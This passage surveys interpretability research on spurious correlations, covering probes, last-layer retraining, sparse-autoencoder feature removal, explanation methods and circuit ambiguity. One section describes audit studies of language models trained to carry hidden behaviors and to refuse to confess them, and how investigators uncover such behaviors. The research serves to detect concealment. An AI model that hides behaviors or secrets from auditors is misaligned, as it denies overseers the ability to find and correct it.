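Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show how large this difference can be. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. On test images, its accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, it was 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could recognize the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird in its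 predictions. The researchers also found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which resembles the weighted sums above.

That network had already learned about birds from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that join an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one. When the two always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the easy picture and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A probe could still identify the harder picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. A network therefore doesn't always represent the intended feature.

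If it does, retraining only the last layer may be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this on four standard benchmarks, where the training data contain some exceptions, using a small set of labeled examples with every group equally represented:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
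| CelebA, hair color | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The results match those of methods that need much more computation, but retraining the last layer can't fix everything. On the shape-and-texture images of Geirhos and colleagues, retraining it on restyled photographs raised a network's preference for shape from 21.4% to only 34.0%, far less than training the whole network on them did. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

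### Why a smile probe and a word probe can be the same probe

Kirichenko and colleagues trained their probes on data in which every combination of features was equally common. Developers who face complete confounding may have only the source data, in which "Is the face smiling?" and "Is the word HAPPY?" have the same answer for every image. The smile probe and the word probe then learn from identical activations and labels, so the same training procedure will produce the same direction for both.

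Suppose one layer represents the face as ±1 and the word more strongly, as ±3. The source activations are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A linear probe that separates them by the widest possible margin has weights proportional to (1, 3). Developers might call it a smile probe, and it would classify every source image correctly. But a smiling face with the word SAD has activations (1, −3), so its score is

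1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8,

and the "smile" probe outputs "not smiling". It mostly detects the word. TCAV would report the same sensitivity to "smile" as to "word", because it would use one vector for both. An intervention along this vector would change both features at once.

More source images wouldn't help, because the concept labels have to come from data in which the features vary separately, such as photographs of faces without lettering and photographs of signs without faces. If the word activation is 0 when an image has no lettering, the face photographs have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe learns the direction (1, 0). These photographs don't have to include conflicts between face and word, so nobody has to decide how the task should label such conflicts.

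The method assumes that the network represents a smile the same way whether or not there is lettering nearby. The outside photographs may also have their own confound. If all the smiling people in them show their teeth, the probe may detect teeth instead of smiles. Even a perfect probe can only help identify the concept the classifier learned, not the one it was intended to learn.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

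Marks and colleagues used outside data in this way to change what a classifier relied on. They trained it to predict professions from short biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession were completely confounded. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

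Single neurons in language models rarely have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that learn to rewrite a vector of activations x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its strength for input x. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any input, which tends to produce directions that people can interpret. Crowd workers rated these features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

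Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with a large effect. Together with their connections, they form a *sparse feature circuit*.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero wherever they occur.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original confounded data.

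The circuit contained 67 features, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. One of them, for example, promoted words associated with women. The table gives accuracies on the balanced test data, first when they scored the classifier's outputs against people's professions and then against their genders:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
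| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labeled data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can calculate from the first two columns how often the classifier followed gender for female professors and male nurses, the people for whom gender and profession give opposite labels. The original classifier did so for about 75% of them. Removing the features reduced this to about 16%, and further training reduced it to 9%, even though the training labels still fitted both concepts.

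This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because the researchers added information of their own. They named the features by looking at text from The Pile, a large general collection in which gender and profession vary separately. They also decided that profession was the intended concept. Someone who wanted to classify biographies by gender could have removed the profession features instead.

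SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted signal in advance. But Marks and colleagues created the confounding and knew that it involved gender, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers would notice an unexpected signal. The autoencoders also didn't reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut could be in that part. The result seems to hold beyond one small model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test on three language models with a faster way of finding the features, and reports similar accuracy.

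### Looking for a feature that nobody suspects

Many developers use simpler explanation methods that don't break a network into features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these methods can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They gave the training images of one class a spurious signal, which was either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then selected classifiers that clearly relied on the signal, meaning that adding it to an image from another class changed the output to the altered class more than 85% of the time. For the "normal" comparison classifiers, this happened less than 10% of the time.

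Feature attribution methods, like Grad-CAM, produce maps that highlight the pixels influencing a classifier's output. For X-rays of hands with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, where a score of 1 meant the two were identical. The basic gradient method scored 0.65 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that didn't. On photographs of dogs, it scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the classifier used it.

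TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them specifically, but it had trouble with the blur even then. When users tested only other concepts, the results for the two kinds of classifiers were statistically indistinguishable.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal:

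| Explanation | People not told about possible signals | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanations when the signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

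Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs that a person's list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and tracks their distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But going deeper into a round Earth shortens both, because the traveler is then on a smaller sphere. This seems contradictory to the person because they are missing the concept of depth.

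To find such contradictions in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare two known concepts, r and l, with a direction j that a sparse autoencoder found without labels. Let Z_rl be the similarity between the known concepts, and S_rj and S_lj their similarities to the new direction. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj).

If Z_rl is −0.8 and the other two similarities are −0.5 and −0.6, the product of those two is +0.3, which has the opposite sign to Z_rl. The size of that product, 0.3, measures the strength of the frustration.

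The result depends on the measure of similarity. Ordinary angles between directions didn't distinguish a round Earth from a flat one in 50 simulations of each (p = 0.118). A measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the predicted label did (p = 0.005). Parisini and colleagues then applied this measure to detecting sarcastic headlines and to telling gulls from terns. In both tasks, adding a missing third concept to a model reduced the frustration between the first two (p = 0.0488 for each). The evidence is weaker than the p-value would normally indicate, because the ten training runs used overlapping data. The researchers also chose concepts whose correlations they already knew to conflict.

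Complete confounding could hide a missing concept from this test. Suppose the known concepts are smile and age, and the missing one is the word. The word always matches the smile on source images, so it correlates positively with the smile and has the same correlation with age as the smile does. The product of the word's two correlations therefore has the same sign as the correlation between smile and age. The word can't cause frustration in terms of correlations until enough conflicting images arrive to change one of these signs.

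### Audits of models with hidden behaviors

Researchers trained each of the 56 language models in *AuditBench* (2026) to have a hidden behavior, and trained some of them further not to confess it. An automated investigator, which isn't told the behavior, tries to discover it with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that use only inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had other models write many varied prompts. Some tools that performed well in separate tests didn't help the investigator.

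*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives clearer evidence that internals can provide extra information. Auditors who received descriptions of a model's active features guessed its secret more often than auditors who saw only its inputs and outputs. The same kind of descriptions from the model before it learned the secret didn't help and sometimes misled them, so the benefit came from traces of the secret itself. However, one model's training had made its activations unrealistically revealing.

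Auditors in both studies can write any prompt, much as developers can construct images in which the face and the word conflict. Internals may matter more when a behavior depends on an input nobody thinks to write, but such behavior is harder to benchmark.

### When several explanations fit one network

More than one mechanism inside a network may account for its outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough that they could list the candidate mechanisms. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

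One common strategy is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interventions to look for where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

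As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

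Whether this matters depends on what people want to know. All the explanations of the XOR network predict the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so any of them is enough to predict labels. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control.

Under complete confounding, however, explanations that fit the source data equally well can make different predictions on other images. In the network that computes face + 2 × word, the part that handles the face labels every source image correctly on its own, and so does the part that handles the word. The face part alone would suggest that the network follows the face, but the network follows the word on every image where the two conflict.

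The intervention described earlier rules out the face circuit, because swapping the word activation changes the output and swapping the face activation doesn't. But it works only if researchers know which activations represent the face and which the word. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, untrained language models perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence when tested with interventions, even though the models couldn't do the task.

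Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this problem, but assumes that networks represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they don't always. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that matching under interventions is necessary but not sufficient, and proposes measuring how similar two implementations are rather than giving a yes-or-no answer.

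Researchers can still narrow the choice greatly by fixing the mapping before they intervene. They could train linear probes on separate photographs of faces and signs, use the probes to locate the two features, and only then predict that swapping the word will change the label, which may turn out to be false. Thousands of circuits might pass this test, but the output would depend on the word in all of them, which is what the developers wanted to know.

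### When a feature's name comes from confounded inputs

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If those inputs are source images, the ones that most activate a feature for the word HAPPY will also show smiling faces, so people may well name the feature "smile". Intervening on the feature won't expose the mistake, because removing it changes the output just as removing a smile detector would.

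Names based on outside data avoid this, as in the biography experiment, as long as the feature means the same thing on deployment inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports some encouraging observations, which the researchers call very preliminary. Its sparse autoencoder learned features from text alone, but they also responded to images. One feature responded both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to specific vulnerabilities in code. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

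A more direct test is whether a network's internals on familiar inputs predict the rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports some success on two tasks, classifying strings of parentheses and turning English statements into questions. Across many trained models, certain attention patterns, which show what parts of an input a model draws on, predicted whether the model would follow a rule based on nested structure. But interventions suggested that some of these patterns worked against that rule. A pattern can therefore indicate which concept a network learned even if the network doesn't use that pattern to compute it.

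But the researchers had to know how the models behaved on the unfamiliar inputs to find out which patterns were predictive. Developers with no conflicting images could look for such patterns in networks trained on a similar task that has them, but they would have to assume that the patterns mean the same thing in their own classifier.
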